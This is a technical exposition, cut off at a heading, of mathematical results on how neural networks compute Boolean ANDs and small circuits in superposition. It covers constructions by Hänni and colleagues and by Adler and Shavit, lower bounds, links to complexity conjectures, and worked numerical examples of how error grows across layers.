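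One neuron can compute the AND of two features exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$. Computing the AND of every pair of F features this way takes F(F − 1)/2 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that far fewer can be enough when few features are active at once.

### What a layer must pass on

Their constructions depend on a precise meaning for "the layer represents this feature". A layer represents features $f_1, \dots, f_F$ ε-linearly if each feature has a readout vector $r_k$ with

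$$|\langle r_k, h(x)\rangle - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every allowed input } x .$$

This requirement for reading a feature limits the error on each input separately, whereas the toy models of Elhage and colleagues limited only an average error.

Linear separability, the property that the collision frontier measures, is a weaker requirement. A feature is linearly separable if some linear score is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. This sets no minimum gap between the two groups of scores, and the next layer needs that gap.

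Hänni and colleagues illustrate the problem with inputs that fill a square, where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. One feature is "x₁ is positive" and the other is "x₂ is positive". Each is separable because its coordinate serves as the score. Compare the points (t, 1) and (−t, 1) for a tiny positive t. The AND is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second. The points are 2t apart, and a layer with finite weights changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. As t shrinks, the two readings converge, so the error at one of the points must approach or exceed 1/2.

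Their theorem makes a stronger claim, that no ReLU layer makes this AND even linearly separable, and that claim is wrong. Four ReLUs can compute the smaller of the two coordinates:

$$\min(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1{+}x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1{-}x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1{-}x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2{-}x_1)\big].$$

This is positive exactly when both coordinates are. The argument about nearby points does show that separability gives the next layer no usable margin.

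With finitely many inputs there is always some margin. Large weights can increase it, but they multiply any cross-talk by the same factor. Borobia and colleagues calculate how much disturbance a linear detector can tolerate. They compare two sets: all weighted averages of activations that contain the feature, and all weighted averages of activations that lack it. The best detector tolerates any disturbance shorter than half the smallest distance between the two sets.

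A neuron can compute the AND of two features that have ε-linear representations. If its input weights are $r_1 + r_2$ and its bias is −1, the input to its ReLU is within 2ε of $z_1 + z_2 - 1$. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the neuron's output is within 2ε of the correct AND, which is twice the error bound for each feature.

### Computing every pair at once

Suppose first that the F inputs are not in superposition, so each has its own entry in the layer below. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs, which includes each input with probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and the neuron's bias is −1. The neuron therefore outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active.

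Averaging the outputs of the roughly p²d neurons whose subsets contain both features k and l gives a readout of their AND. When m other features in such a neuron's subset are active, the cross-talk depends on how many of k and l are active.

| Active members of the pair | Output of a shared neuron | Correct value | Average cross-talk, s features active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + m | 1 | (s − 2)p |
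| One | m | 0 | (s − 1)p |
| Neither | m − 1, or 0 if m = 0 | 0 | about s(s − 1)p²/2 |

Cross-talk is largest when exactly one member of the pair is active. That member cancels the bias, so one other active feature in the subset is enough to produce an output. When neither member is active, two other features in the subset must be active. All the weights are positive, so cross-talk terms never cancel and every error makes the output too high. The bounds in the paper are larger by a factor of s because they assume the maximum interference in every affected neuron.

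For example, with 1,000 features, giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons. With 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, each pair instead shares about 25 neurons. When three features are active, the average cross-talk in the three cases is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.007. These averages are all far below 1/2, so a threshold of 1/2 usually gives the correct answer.

The worst case is again much worse than the average. When one or both members of the pair are active, the cross-talk is exactly a sum over the other active features. Each adds the fraction of the pair's shared neurons that it also feeds. That fraction is 5 per cent on average, or 1.25 of the 25 neurons, but among the 998 other features, one typically feeds 6 and several feed 5. If one member of the pair is active along with the three worst others, the readout is 16/25 = 0.64, and the AND seems to be present though it is not. Three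 random others would give 0.15 on average.

This structure also allows a guarantee for one particular set of weights. If no third feature feeds more than a fraction η of the neurons that any pair shares, then the cross-talk on every AND is at most (s − 1)η for every input with at most s active features. This bound has the same form as the coherence bound sμ for stored features, and it involves no probability. Checking the condition for 1,000 features means computing about 500 million fractions, which is easy for a computer.

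Hänni and colleagues set p to log²F/√d, so that each pair shares about log⁴F neurons. The extra logarithms ensure that even the pair with the fewest shared neurons has enough. In the example, the average pair shares 25 neurons, but one of the 499,500 pairs will share only about six. The resulting width is of order log⁸F/ε², which grows more slowly than any power of F. At practical sizes, however, the logarithmic factor is large. For F = 1,000, log⁸F is about 5 million with natural logarithms, ten times the number of neurons needed to give each pair its own. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as F becomes very large.

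### When the inputs are in superposition

In a real network the inputs share dimensions too, so each neuron reads its subset from overlapping directions. It adds up about pF readouts, each with an error of order $1/\sqrt d$. If the errors have random signs, their sum is of order $\sqrt{pF/d}$. With p close to $1/\sqrt d$, this is $\sqrt F/d^{3/4}$, which stays small only if d is at least of order $F^{2/3}$, the width in the paper's abstract.

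The body of the paper states a smaller width, of order $\sqrt F/\varepsilon^2$. The appendix derives this width from a general theorem about M inputs and roughly M chosen AND gates, for which the same noise calculation requires a width of about $M^{2/3}$. The derivation switches off all but $\sqrt M$ of the inputs and computes the AND of every pair of remaining inputs, which is again roughly M gates. But $M^{2/3}$ is the 4/3 power of the number of remaining inputs, well above its square root. The derivation therefore does not support the exponent 1/2, and the exponent for this construction should be 2/3.

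### Random weights also compute ANDs

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias computes all the pairwise ANDs, so neither exponent is a general limit for a single layer. To compute the AND of two features, the readout adds the outputs of neurons where the two features' input weights have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of neurons where the signs differ, and rescales the total.

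If feature k is inactive, $w_k$ has no effect on the neuron's output. Its sign is then effectively random relative to that output, so the added and subtracted outputs cancel on average. If both features are active, they push the neuron's input in the same direction when their weights have the same sign and in opposite directions when the signs differ. The ReLU passes positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, so neurons with matching signs have a higher average output, and this difference is the signal.

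Other active features interfere with the signal. With s features active, the signal in each neuron shrinks like $1/\sqrt s$ while the random variation grows like $\sqrt s$, so averaging over d neurons leaves an error of order $s/\sqrt d$. For fixed s, this matches the $1/\sqrt d$ error that the paper proves.

No neuron here has to reconstruct a list of features, so no neuron adds up noisy readouts. The inputs can be in superposition, and F can be any fixed power of d, as long as the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. The proof also requires all activations to have nearly the same length, because the correct rescaling depends on s. A readout scaled for 16 active features gives only about 1/2 for a true AND when 64 are active. Hänni and colleagues solve this with a small network that pads each activation to a standard length, which raises the depth from one layer to three.

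Random weights also produce ANDs that the network doesn't use, so a linear probe could find "A and B" in a layer even when the network makes no use of it. Hänni and colleagues suggest this may explain an earlier finding that probes can recover arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models, and they warn that a successful probe is weak evidence of use. These accidental features also matter to a proof, because when s inputs are active, s(s − 1)/2 of their pairwise ANDs are true. A later readout may therefore have many more active features in its context than the circuit's designers had in mind.

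### Stacking layers and resetting the error

A single layer can also compute the AND of any n inputs, using the same random subsets with a bias of 1 − n and a suitable p. A weighted sum of ANDs can express any Boolean function. For example, the XOR of a and b is a + b − 2(a AND b). But a gate at depth L in a circuit can depend on $2^L$ inputs, and the width of the one-layer version grows exponentially with L, so a deep circuit needs a deep network.

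In a deep network the errors compound. With the simple neuron above, each layer doubles ε, so an error of 1/64, a typical overlap at width 4,096, reaches 1/2 after five layers. Errors can also grow in the random-weight layer, since its theorem allows an incoming error of ε to become about $\sqrt{s\varepsilon}$, which is larger than ε whenever ε is below 1.

Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each layer of gates. It assigns each feature to a random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ neurons, with a random sign, +1 or −1, for each. Every neuron sums the features assigned to it, each multiplied by its sign. Without errors this sum would be a whole number, because every feature is 0 or 1. The layer then applies a staircase function made from ReLUs, which is flat within 1/3 of each whole number from −2 to 2. If the accumulated error in a neuron is below 1/3, its output is exactly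 that whole number.

The result is a new encoding of the same features. Multiplying the outputs of feature k's neurons by their signs and then averaging them gives an estimate of feature k. The other active features together use about one of these $\sqrt{d/s}$ neurons, so the new error is about $\sqrt{s/d}$, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the size of the incoming error.

The reset works only if the incoming errors are small enough. Each neuron reads about $F/\sqrt{ds}$ features, and errors of size ε with random signs add up to about $\varepsilon\,(F/\sqrt{ds})^{1/2}$. For this to stay below 1/3 at fixed s, ε can be at most of order $d^{1/4}/F^{1/2}$. Since cross-talk cannot fall below the floor of about $d^{-1/2}$, the two fit together only if

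$$d^{-1/2} \lesssim \frac{d^{1/4}}{F^{1/2}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad F \lesssim d^{1.5}.$$

A network that alternates gates with error correction can carry out a circuit of width F and depth L using width about $F^{2/3}s^2$ and depth 2L, where L can be any fixed power of F. The exponent 2/3 comes from solving the limit $F \lesssim d^{1.5}$ for d, where ≲ ignores constants and logarithms.

The constants are large here too. The worked example in the previous section had 4,096 neurons and 65,536 features, which is a quarter of d^1.5. With one active feature, each correction neuron would read about 1,024 features, each with a typical error of 1/64. The sum of these errors has a standard deviation of 0.5, so rounding would fail in about half the neurons.

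In verification terms, the correction layer has a contract that assumes every readout arrives within one tolerance of 0 or 1 and guarantees that every readout leaves within another. Hänni and colleagues define this kind of guarantee formally and note that it is vacuous if no activation can satisfy the assumption. The assumption covers every feature in the layer, so one circuit cannot establish it alone. It also requires features to be either on or off, since rounding would destroy intermediate values, and Hänni and colleagues list this restriction among the limits of their theory. They cite plateaus in the language model GPT-2 small, where small changes to an activation barely change the output, as weak evidence that trained networks correct errors.

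### Which inputs the theorems cover

The proofs choose some weights at random and bound the probability of failure for each input separately. Hänni and colleagues call a probability negligible if it shrinks faster than every power of 1/F. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the input, as long as they choose it before the weights are drawn. If the adversary can inspect the weights first, the proof needs a uniform guarantee, which means that the same weights work for every input.

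One way to get a statement about a single network is to average. If each input fails with probability at most δ over the draw of the weights, then on average a network fails on at most a fraction δ of inputs, so some network does at least that well. This works for any number of active features, but it doesn't show which inputs fail. The theorem on deep circuits has this form. It covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit is s-sparse, both at the input and at every intermediate layer.

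By the union bound, the chance that a draw fails on at least one input is at most the sum of its chances of failing on each input. At most $F^s$ inputs have exactly s active features, so this sum is at most $F^s\delta$. If s is fixed, $F^s\delta$ goes to zero as F grows, because $\delta$ shrinks faster than any power of F. Almost every draw then works on every s-sparse input.

| Result from Hänni and colleagues | Inputs covered | What the probability is over |
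|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ANDs, constructed weights | Every s-sparse input, for fixed s | None: suitable weights exist |
| Pairwise ANDs, random weights | Every s-sparse input, for fixed s | The draw of the weights |
| Error-correction layer | Any one input, fixed in advance | The draw of the layer |
| Deep circuits | All but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit is s-sparse | None: suitable weights exist |

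For fixed s, the union bound extends the last two rows to every such input as well, because a negligible fraction of $F^s$ inputs is less than one input once F is large enough.

If s grows with F, the number of inputs grows faster than any power of F, so δ must be smaller for the argument to work. Hänni and colleagues remark that adjusting the logarithmic factors can make δ as small as $\exp(-(\log F)^c)$ for any chosen c, which is small enough when s is at most a power of log F.

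For larger s, the union bound requires a much wider layer. Vompa's bound for reading stored features, $2F\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2s)$, covers one set of s active features, for which a width of order s log F is enough. There are up to $F^s$ such sets, and the sum over all of them is small only if $d\varepsilon^2/2s$ exceeds about s log F, which requires a width of order s² log F. Counting the sets more carefully could not reduce this width much, because it is already close to Garg and colleagues' lower limit for linear readouts.

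These theorems show that good weights exist, or that most random weights are good, once F is large enough, but they give no figure for "large enough". Training also does not draw weights at random. The theorems therefore do not certify any existing network, and proving something about a trained layer requires checking a property of its own weights, such as the limit η on three-way overlaps.

### Whether d^1.5 is a limit on superposition

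Some constructions compute more than d^1.5 ANDs. The one in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) computes close to d² ANDs without error by restoring exact values after each stage.

Borobia and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible because the d^1.5 limit comes from matching the errors one particular gate layer produces to the errors one particular correction layer tolerates. They call the limit "a template-specific certificate, not an impossibility result for other implementations". They first argued this in May 2026 and kept the argument in a later revision.

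A rough calculation shows why this template has the limit it does. If the correction layer assigns each feature to n neurons, with s fixed, each neuron reads Fn/d features.

If n is above $\sqrt d$, the error after correction stays near $1/\sqrt d$ and the noise condition limits F to about d²/n, so using fewer neurons per feature raises the limit. If n is below $\sqrt d$, some pairs of features share a single neuron, which causes an error of 1/n. The limit on F is then about dn, so using fewer neurons per feature lowers it. The limit is highest at $n = \sqrt d$, where F can reach about d^1.5.

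The calculation treats every readout as having the largest possible error. When n is small, only a few inactive features share a neuron with an active one, and the rest have no error from this source. A proof that accounted for this could allow more features.

The answer also depends on which resources one counts. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) examines which Boolean functions a single layer of threshold units can read from one stored code. Each gate has its own unit, but d counts only the width of the stored vector.

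Borobia and colleagues conjecture that a correction layer of width close to d could handle almost d² features at fixed s. It would have to tolerate incoming errors of order $d^{1/2}/F^{1/2}$, compared with $d^{1/4}/F^{1/2}$ for the layer of Hänni and colleagues. The improvement has to come from this tolerance, because no linear readout can reduce the cross-talk below about $d^{-1/2}$. The conjecture, which is still open, includes noisy inputs because a correction layer that worked only on exact inputs would be useless in a stack.

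## Can a network compute in superposition with no errors at all?

A network can compute in superposition without errors if only a few features are ever active at once and someone designs the weights. Adler and Shavit (2024, revised 2026) construct a network that computes F pairwise ANDs with a width of order √F log F, so d neurons can compute close to d² ANDs. Every result is exactly right on every input with at most two active features. Inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and the number of layers does not grow with F. By comparison, the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues leaves a small error after every step, and their proof covers only up to about d^1.5 features.

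### Small codes

Each of the m input features is either 0 or 1 and has a code, a random set of neurons that includes each neuron with a small probability p. To compress a list of feature values, the network adds up the codes of the active features, so each neuron's value is the number of active features whose codes contain it. In matrix form, the values of the d neurons are x = Cy, where y is the list of m feature values and C is a d × m matrix of zeros and ones. A second matrix, D, decompresses the list by averaging the values of the neurons in each code. The result is at least 1 for an active feature, and it is above 0 for an inactive feature only if that feature's code shares neurons with the code of an active one.

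The layer from the earlier worked example, with 4,096 neurons and 65,536 features, fits this scheme well, because 4,096 is √65,536 × log₂ 65,536. If p is 1/256, a code has about 16 neurons, and about 6 per cent of code pairs share a neuron. When one feature is active, about 94 per cent of the absent features read exactly 0, and most of the others read about 1/16. With random directions, almost every absent feature would have an error, typically about 1/64. The mean squared cross-talk is about the same in both cases, since neither can go below the floor, but the codes concentrate it in a small fraction of the features.

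This concentration is why the construction can pass d^1.5, because Adler and Shavit count how many absent features have any error at all.

The network cannot clean up the decompressed list directly, because each ReLU acts on one neuron and the list has m entries while the layer has only d neurons. The network has to compress the list again before it applies any nonlinearity.

### Reordering features exactly

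The simplest task is to change the order of the features. The input encodes a list y, and the output should encode the same values in a different order, Py, where P is a permutation matrix. The weight matrix T = CPD decompresses, reorders and recompresses. The designer multiplies the three matrices in advance, so the network stores only a d × d matrix and never holds the long list. Applied to the input, it gives

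$$T x \;=\; C P y \;+\; C P\,(DC - I)\,y .$$

The first term is the correct answer. The second is noise from decompression, summed at each output neuron over all the features whose new codes contain that neuron. The noise is never negative, so it can only raise a neuron's value. Adler and Shavit show that it has order m log²m/d² in every neuron, so a width of order √m log m, with a large enough constant, keeps it below 1/4.

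Two ReLU steps then remove the noise. The first computes z = ReLU(x − 1/4) and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2z). Together, these turn every value up to 1/4 into exactly 0 and every value from 3/4 upwards into exactly 1. A neuron that two active features share comes out as 1 instead of 2, but this is harmless because both features are still read as 1. Because no noise remains, the network can repeat the operation any number of times.

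The constant matters at practical sizes. In the worked example, each neuron belongs to about 256 codes and one active feature gives each absent feature an average reading of 1/256, so the noise in a neuron averages about 1, as large as the signal. With codes of 16 neurons, the noise falls with the square of the width, so a layer of 16,384 neurons would reduce it to 1/16 per active feature. Even then, with two features active, roughly one neuron in twenty would exceed the tolerance of 1/4. That layer has a quarter as many neurons as features, so the savings become large only with many more features.

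### Output channels for pairwise AND

Suppose first that each input feature appears in at most one AND. Adler and Shavit give each AND its own random code, which they call an output channel, and connect both of its inputs to the neurons in that code. Each of those neurons then works like a single AND neuron, with a bias of −1 and a ReLU. A second matrix averages over each channel to read off the result and writes it into a fresh code for the next stage. In full,

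$$x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(C_1' D_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(C_0 D_0\, x_0 + b)\big),$$

where $D_0$ and $D_1$ decompress, $C_0$ routes inputs to channels, $C_1'$ compresses the results and b is the bias.

Decompressing the input creates noise by giving some absent features small readings, which add up in each neuron. Channels also overlap, so two active inputs that belong to different ANDs can by chance reach the same few neurons and produce a false 1 there. Averaging over a channel dilutes these false values, because only a few of its roughly log F neurons have them. Adler and Shavit prove that both kinds of noise stay below any chosen constant if the width is a large enough multiple of √F log F.

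The bias needs to be slightly below −1, because at exactly −1 a neuron that correctly receives 1 from a single active input passes on any noise added to that 1. A bias of −5/4 removes noise up to 1/4 and leaves at least 3/4 in the neurons where both inputs are active, which is enough for the later thresholding step.

Later work found channels like these in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

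### Inputs that feed many ANDs

Adler and Shavit define the feature influence of an input as the number of output features that can change when that input flips. For pairwise ANDs, this is the number of ANDs that use the input.

An input with high influence has to connect to many channels. With 65,536 ANDs in the 4,096-neuron layer, an input that feeds 16 of them connects to about 250 neurons. Two such inputs share about 15 neurons by chance, nearly as many as a real channel contains. If each fed 64 ANDs, they would share about 200, and the false signal would be much stronger than the true one. Adler and Shavit set the boundary between light and heavy inputs at $F^{1/4}$, which is 16 here.

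Heavy inputs need a different arrangement, which works because there can't be many of them. The $F$ ANDs have $2F$ input slots, so fewer than $2F^{3/4}$ inputs can each fill more than $F^{1/4}$ slots, which in the example means fewer than 8,192 heavy inputs. Each heavy input gets one large random code that does not depend on the ANDs it feeds, much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues.

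| Inputs of the AND | ANDs each input feeds, for F = 65,536 | How the network computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Two light inputs | At most 16 | Each AND has its own small code, and both inputs connect to it |
| Two heavy inputs | More than 16 | Each input has a code of about 256 neurons, and two codes share about 16 |
| One light, one heavy | Light: at most 16; heavy: 17 to 256 | The light input connects to a random sixteenth of the heavy input's neurons |
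| One light, one super-heavy | Light: at most 16; super-heavy: more than 256 | The super-heavy input has private neurons in the incoming encoding, and a cutoff neuron guards the outputs |

Each super-heavy input connects to a constant fraction of the neurons in its group, so two active together would create false results throughout the group. The cutoff neuron prevents this. It sums the super-heavy inputs with a bias of −1, so it turns on only when two are active, and a large negative weight then forces every output of the group to 0. This causes no errors when only those two features are active, because no AND in the group combines two super-heavy inputs. If a light input is active as well, however, the cutoff also sets the true ANDs of that light input with the super-heavy ones to 0. A third active feature can therefore make a correct result wrong, even when it isn't an input to that AND.

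Adler and Shavit give each of the four groups its own rows and columns in every matrix except the final compressor, which writes all the results into one shared encoding for the next stage. Before the compressor, the neurons of one group cannot affect another, so an analyst can verify each group separately. The separation is coarse, because thousands of ANDs may share a group's neurons. It also requires more width, since each group gets the full √F log F neurons no matter how few ANDs it contains.

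### The cost of more active features

The cutoff neuron fails with three active features, so Adler and Shavit handle more active features by making copies of the whole problem. They arrange the copies in pairs and send each input at random to one copy in each pair. A copy that receives three or more active inputs outputs zeros. The AND of two active inputs is correct as long as at least one copy receives both of them and no other active inputs. The network then adds up the copies' outputs and caps the total at 1.

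Given s active features, one pair of copies separates a particular pair of them from the rest with probability $1/2^{s-1}$. Separating every pair in every possible set takes about $s\,2^s \log m$ copies, and the width grows by the same factor. Without the logarithm, the factor is about 10,000 for 10 active features, 3 × 10¹⁰ for 30, and 6 × 10¹⁶ for 50, which is a normal number for some of the released dictionaries.

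Such factors cancel the benefit of superposition unless F is enormous. If all the hidden constants were 1, a network that allowed 10 active features would have fewer neurons than ANDs only once F passed about 6 × 10¹⁴. For 30 active features, F would have to pass about 10²⁹. Adler and Shavit cite a study that extracted roughly twelve million interpretable features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They think the true number is probably orders of magnitude higher, but that would still be far below these thresholds.

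The exponential growth in network size with the number of active features, s, may be specific to this construction. Adler and Shavit list it as a limitation, and their lower bounds already apply with two active features, so the bounds don't imply that more active features require exponentially more neurons. The deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues need a width that grows only like s², although they fit fewer features per neuron.

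### Why d² is close to the limit

The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose one architecture can reorder F features in any way, depending on its weights. Each of the F! possible orders needs different weights, so describing the weights takes at least log₂(F!) bits, which is of order F log F. For 65,536 features this is about 954,000 bits. The same reasoning applies to F pairwise ANDs, because a network must output them in a particular order.

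If each weight matrix is d × d, the number of matrices is fixed and each weight takes a constant number of bits, then d² must be at least of order F log F, so d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with one bit per weight could reorder at most about 900,000 features, and more bits per weight would raise the limit. By contrast, the number of features that d neurons can store grows exponentially with d when the number of active features is fixed.

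Allowing errors reduces the required width by at most a constant factor. Adler and Shavit prove a bound of the same order for networks that give wrong answers on a constant fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. They choose a large family of functions that differ from each other on so many inputs that a network with errors is still closer to its own function than to any other. For pairwise ANDs, they can't use random pairs of active features as the test inputs, because most pairs make none of the F ANDs true and a network that always answered 0 would be nearly perfect. They instead use F inputs, each of which makes exactly one AND true, and the bound for ANDs applies to errors on those inputs.

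This is consistent with the random-weight layer of Hänni and colleagues, where far more than d² ANDs can be read from d neurons. Each AND there has its own readout vector, and those vectors hold the information about which AND is which. The d²/log d limit applies when the network itself has to sort out the results and pass them on in compressed form.

The bound also concerns what an architecture can do across many tasks. Almost all orders of the outputs need long descriptions, but a particular network computes one function, which might have a short one. If their order doesn't matter, the bound falls to about F bits, provided F is at most half the number of possible pairs.

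### What happens without a sparsity limit

Linear readouts cannot deliver ANDs in superposition if any combination of inputs may be active. Take F ANDs of distinct pairs of inputs and rewrite each one as

$$x y = \tfrac14\big[\,1 + (2x-1) + (2y-1) + (2x-1)(2y-1)\,\big].$$

Averaged over all possible inputs, the product terms of different ANDs are uncorrelated, and each has size 1/4. Whatever the d neurons compute, combinations of their outputs span at most d dimensions, so they can match at most d of these F terms. The mean squared error per AND is therefore at least (1 − d/F)/16 for a network of any depth. With 16 ANDs per neuron, the typical error is at least 0.24. The formula (x + y)/2 − 1/4 uses no computed features and is off by exactly 1/4 on every input, so the network would gain almost nothing.

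A nonlinear decoder could escape this argument, and the evidence about that case depends on an unproved conjecture. Adler and Shavit report an observation by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams that if a single layer with no sparsity limit could compute pairwise ANDs with d of smaller order than F/log F, it would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture concerns the problem of finding an orthogonal pair between two lists of N binary vectors, each with c log N entries. Two vectors are orthogonal if they have no 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about N² steps, and under the conjecture no algorithm needs only $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps for some fixed ε > 0 and every c.

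Suppose the layer takes one vector from each list, side by side, and computes one AND for each position. The two vectors are orthogonal exactly when every AND is false, so if the layer's output encodes the ANDs exactly, the orthogonal pairs are those that produce one particular activation. A pair produces that activation when it meets one or two conditions per neuron, each comparing a number that depends only on the first vector with one that depends only on the second. Standard data structures can search the lists for a pair that meets all the conditions in about N(log N)^{2d} steps. Since F is c log N, if d is of smaller order than F/log F, the factor (log N)^{2d} grows more slowly than any power of N, and the search would take hardly more than N steps.

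The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is still open, but it has lost much of its support. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two related conjectures, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and the other about finding shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had been the main reason to believe the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that Mazor and Pass have since posted a simpler refutation of the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also rules out the strong version.

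Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, explains why this does not settle the matter. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would have refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, but refuting the hypothesis does not imply that such an algorithm exists, and nobody has turned the new algorithms into one. The best known method still approaches N² steps as c grows. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, removed another support for the version of the conjecture with longer vectors. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) notes that one strong hypothesis about formulas with clauses of unlimited length remains open. That hypothesis also supports only the version with longer vectors, and Williams's remark needs the version with short ones.

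Chukhin also proves the conjecture for circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers, when the vectors' length is polynomial in log N. This is limited reassurance, because Fischer points out that algebraic algorithms refuted the other hypotheses, and such circuits are very inefficient even at computing parity. Williams, in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds*, had already suggested a possible way to refute the conjecture. The remark about single layers is therefore weaker evidence than when Adler and Shavit first reported it. The bound for linear readouts does not depend on any conjecture.

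### The guarantee as a contract

In the notation of a contract, the construction achieves ε = 0 when the allowed contexts are those in which at most two features in the layer are active, or at most s with the copies. The random choice of codes sometimes fails, so Adler and Shavit test the finished network on every pair of active inputs and draw new codes if any test fails. The guarantee for two active features is therefore deterministic. For 65,536 inputs, testing every pair takes about 2.1 billion tests, which is manageable. Ten active features would require about 4 × 10⁴¹ tests, so the designer has to rely on the proof that a random draw very probably works for all sets of ten at once.

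Each stage is guaranteed to output exact zeros and ones, so the next stage gets the clean input it requires. Sparsity is harder to ensure, because four active inputs can make six pairwise ANDs true, which may exceed the next stage's limit on active inputs. The designer has to know that the intended circuit stays sparse at every stage and on every allowed input, and checking individual AND gates cannot establish this.

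The proof shows that networks built this way can compute in superposition and still have exact guarantees. Like the theorems about random weights, it does not certify a trained network.

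## What happens when many circuits share a network over several layers?

The networks of Adler and Shavit compute ANDs, whose results are 0 or 1, so thresholding can restore the exact values after each stage. Many other small computations don't have a fixed set of correct outputs to round to. For example, a circuit that rotates a vector can output any point on a circle, so rounding would destroy its answer. In October 2024, interpretability researchers proposed a general way to pack small networks of any kind into a larger one, called circuits in superposition. A corrected version followed in June 2025. Its circuits run for many layers without separate correction layers, so it is useful for studying how cross-talk grows with depth.

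### Packing small networks into a large one

Suppose T small networks, called circuits, share a host network, and each circuit has w neurons per layer. The host has the same number of layers as each circuit and d neurons per layer, where d is smaller than Tw, so the circuits cannot all have their own neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input. (This z is unrelated to the feature values $z_i$ of earlier sections.) An inactive circuit receives only zeros, and all its neurons should be zero.

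This section's example uses d = 10,000, w = 10, T = 5,000 and z = 3. If each circuit neuron counts as a feature, the layer holds F = 50,000 features, or five per network neuron, and at most s = zw = 30 of them are active.

The designers divide each host layer into w blocks of d/w neurons (1,000 in the example). The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. This separates neurons of the same circuit, which tend to be active together. Within its block, each circuit neuron has S copies on S different host neurons, and any two circuits share at most one host neuron per block. To limit the overlap this way, the designers space each circuit's copies at equal steps and choose the step sizes by their prime factors.

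To run a circuit, the host weights average the S copies of each circuit neuron, apply the circuit's own weights, and write the results to the S neurons assigned in the next layer. The whole weight matrix is the sum of these operations:

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\,G_t\,U_t .$$

$U_t$ does the averaging, $G_t$ holds the weights of circuit t, and $E_t$ writes the copies. The sum runs over all T circuits. When a circuit is inactive, its activations are zero, but its weights are still in the matrix.

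### The leak and its return

We measure errors in units where an active circuit's activation has length 1, and assume that the circuits' weights preserve the length of a typical vector. The designer can load the first layer exactly as needed, so the only error there comes from shared neurons.

Consider the readout of an inactive circuit. A particular active circuit has S copies in each block of d/w neurons, so it shares one with the inactive circuit with probability S²w/d. If it does, the average over S copies picks up 1/S of its signal. The mean squared leak is therefore

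$$\frac{S^2 w}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{S^2} = \frac{w}{d}$$

for each active circuit, and zw/d for z of them. The typical overlap error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{zw}{d}},$$

or 0.055 in the example. Since s = zw, this is the same $\sqrt{s/d}$ as the typical cross-talk between stored features. For an active circuit only the other z − 1 contribute, which gives 0.045.

At the second layer, a larger error appears. Every inactive circuit that has picked up a leak now applies its own weights to it and writes the result to its assigned neurons. Most of those neurons belong only to inactive circuits, and a negative bias keeps them at zero. But the neurons of an active circuit have to be open to pass its signal, and they also pass whatever the other circuits write there. Each inactive circuit's noise has mean square zw/d, a fraction w/d of that reaches the active circuit's readout, and there are about T inactive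 circuits. Multiplying the three gives the propagation error,

$$\sqrt{T\cdot\frac{w}{d}\cdot\frac{zw}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{zTw^2}{d^2}},$$

which is 0.12 in the example.

Active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the leak comes back to the active circuits as noise. This propagation error is larger than the overlap error by a factor of $\sqrt{Tw/d}$, which exceeds 1 whenever the circuits are in superposition. When three circuits are active on a given input, most of the error in them therefore comes from the 4,997 inactive ones.

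An active circuit cannot discard the noise it has received, because any change in its input may be part of its signal. It carries the old noise forward and receives a fresh amount at every layer. If the amounts are independent, their mean squares add, and the typical error at layer l is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(l-1)\,zTw^2}{d^2}} .$$

Noise does not build up in inactive circuits because the bias removes most of it at each layer. Without the bias, every neuron would be open, noise would pass through the weights of all $T$ circuits, and the error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{Tw/d}$ per layer.

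| Layer | Active circuits, inactive neurons stay off | Inactive circuits, inactive neurons stay off | Any circuit, every neuron open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.055 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.055 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.055 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.055 | 15 |

These figures include only the leading terms and ignore constant factors. With every neuron open, the noise is larger than the signal by layer 5. With suppression, the noise is about a third of the signal at layer 8.

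Single-layer experiments cannot show any of this, because the propagation error first appears at layer 2. The designers recommend adding noise to the inputs of one-layer toy models to imitate a later layer.

### What the first version got wrong

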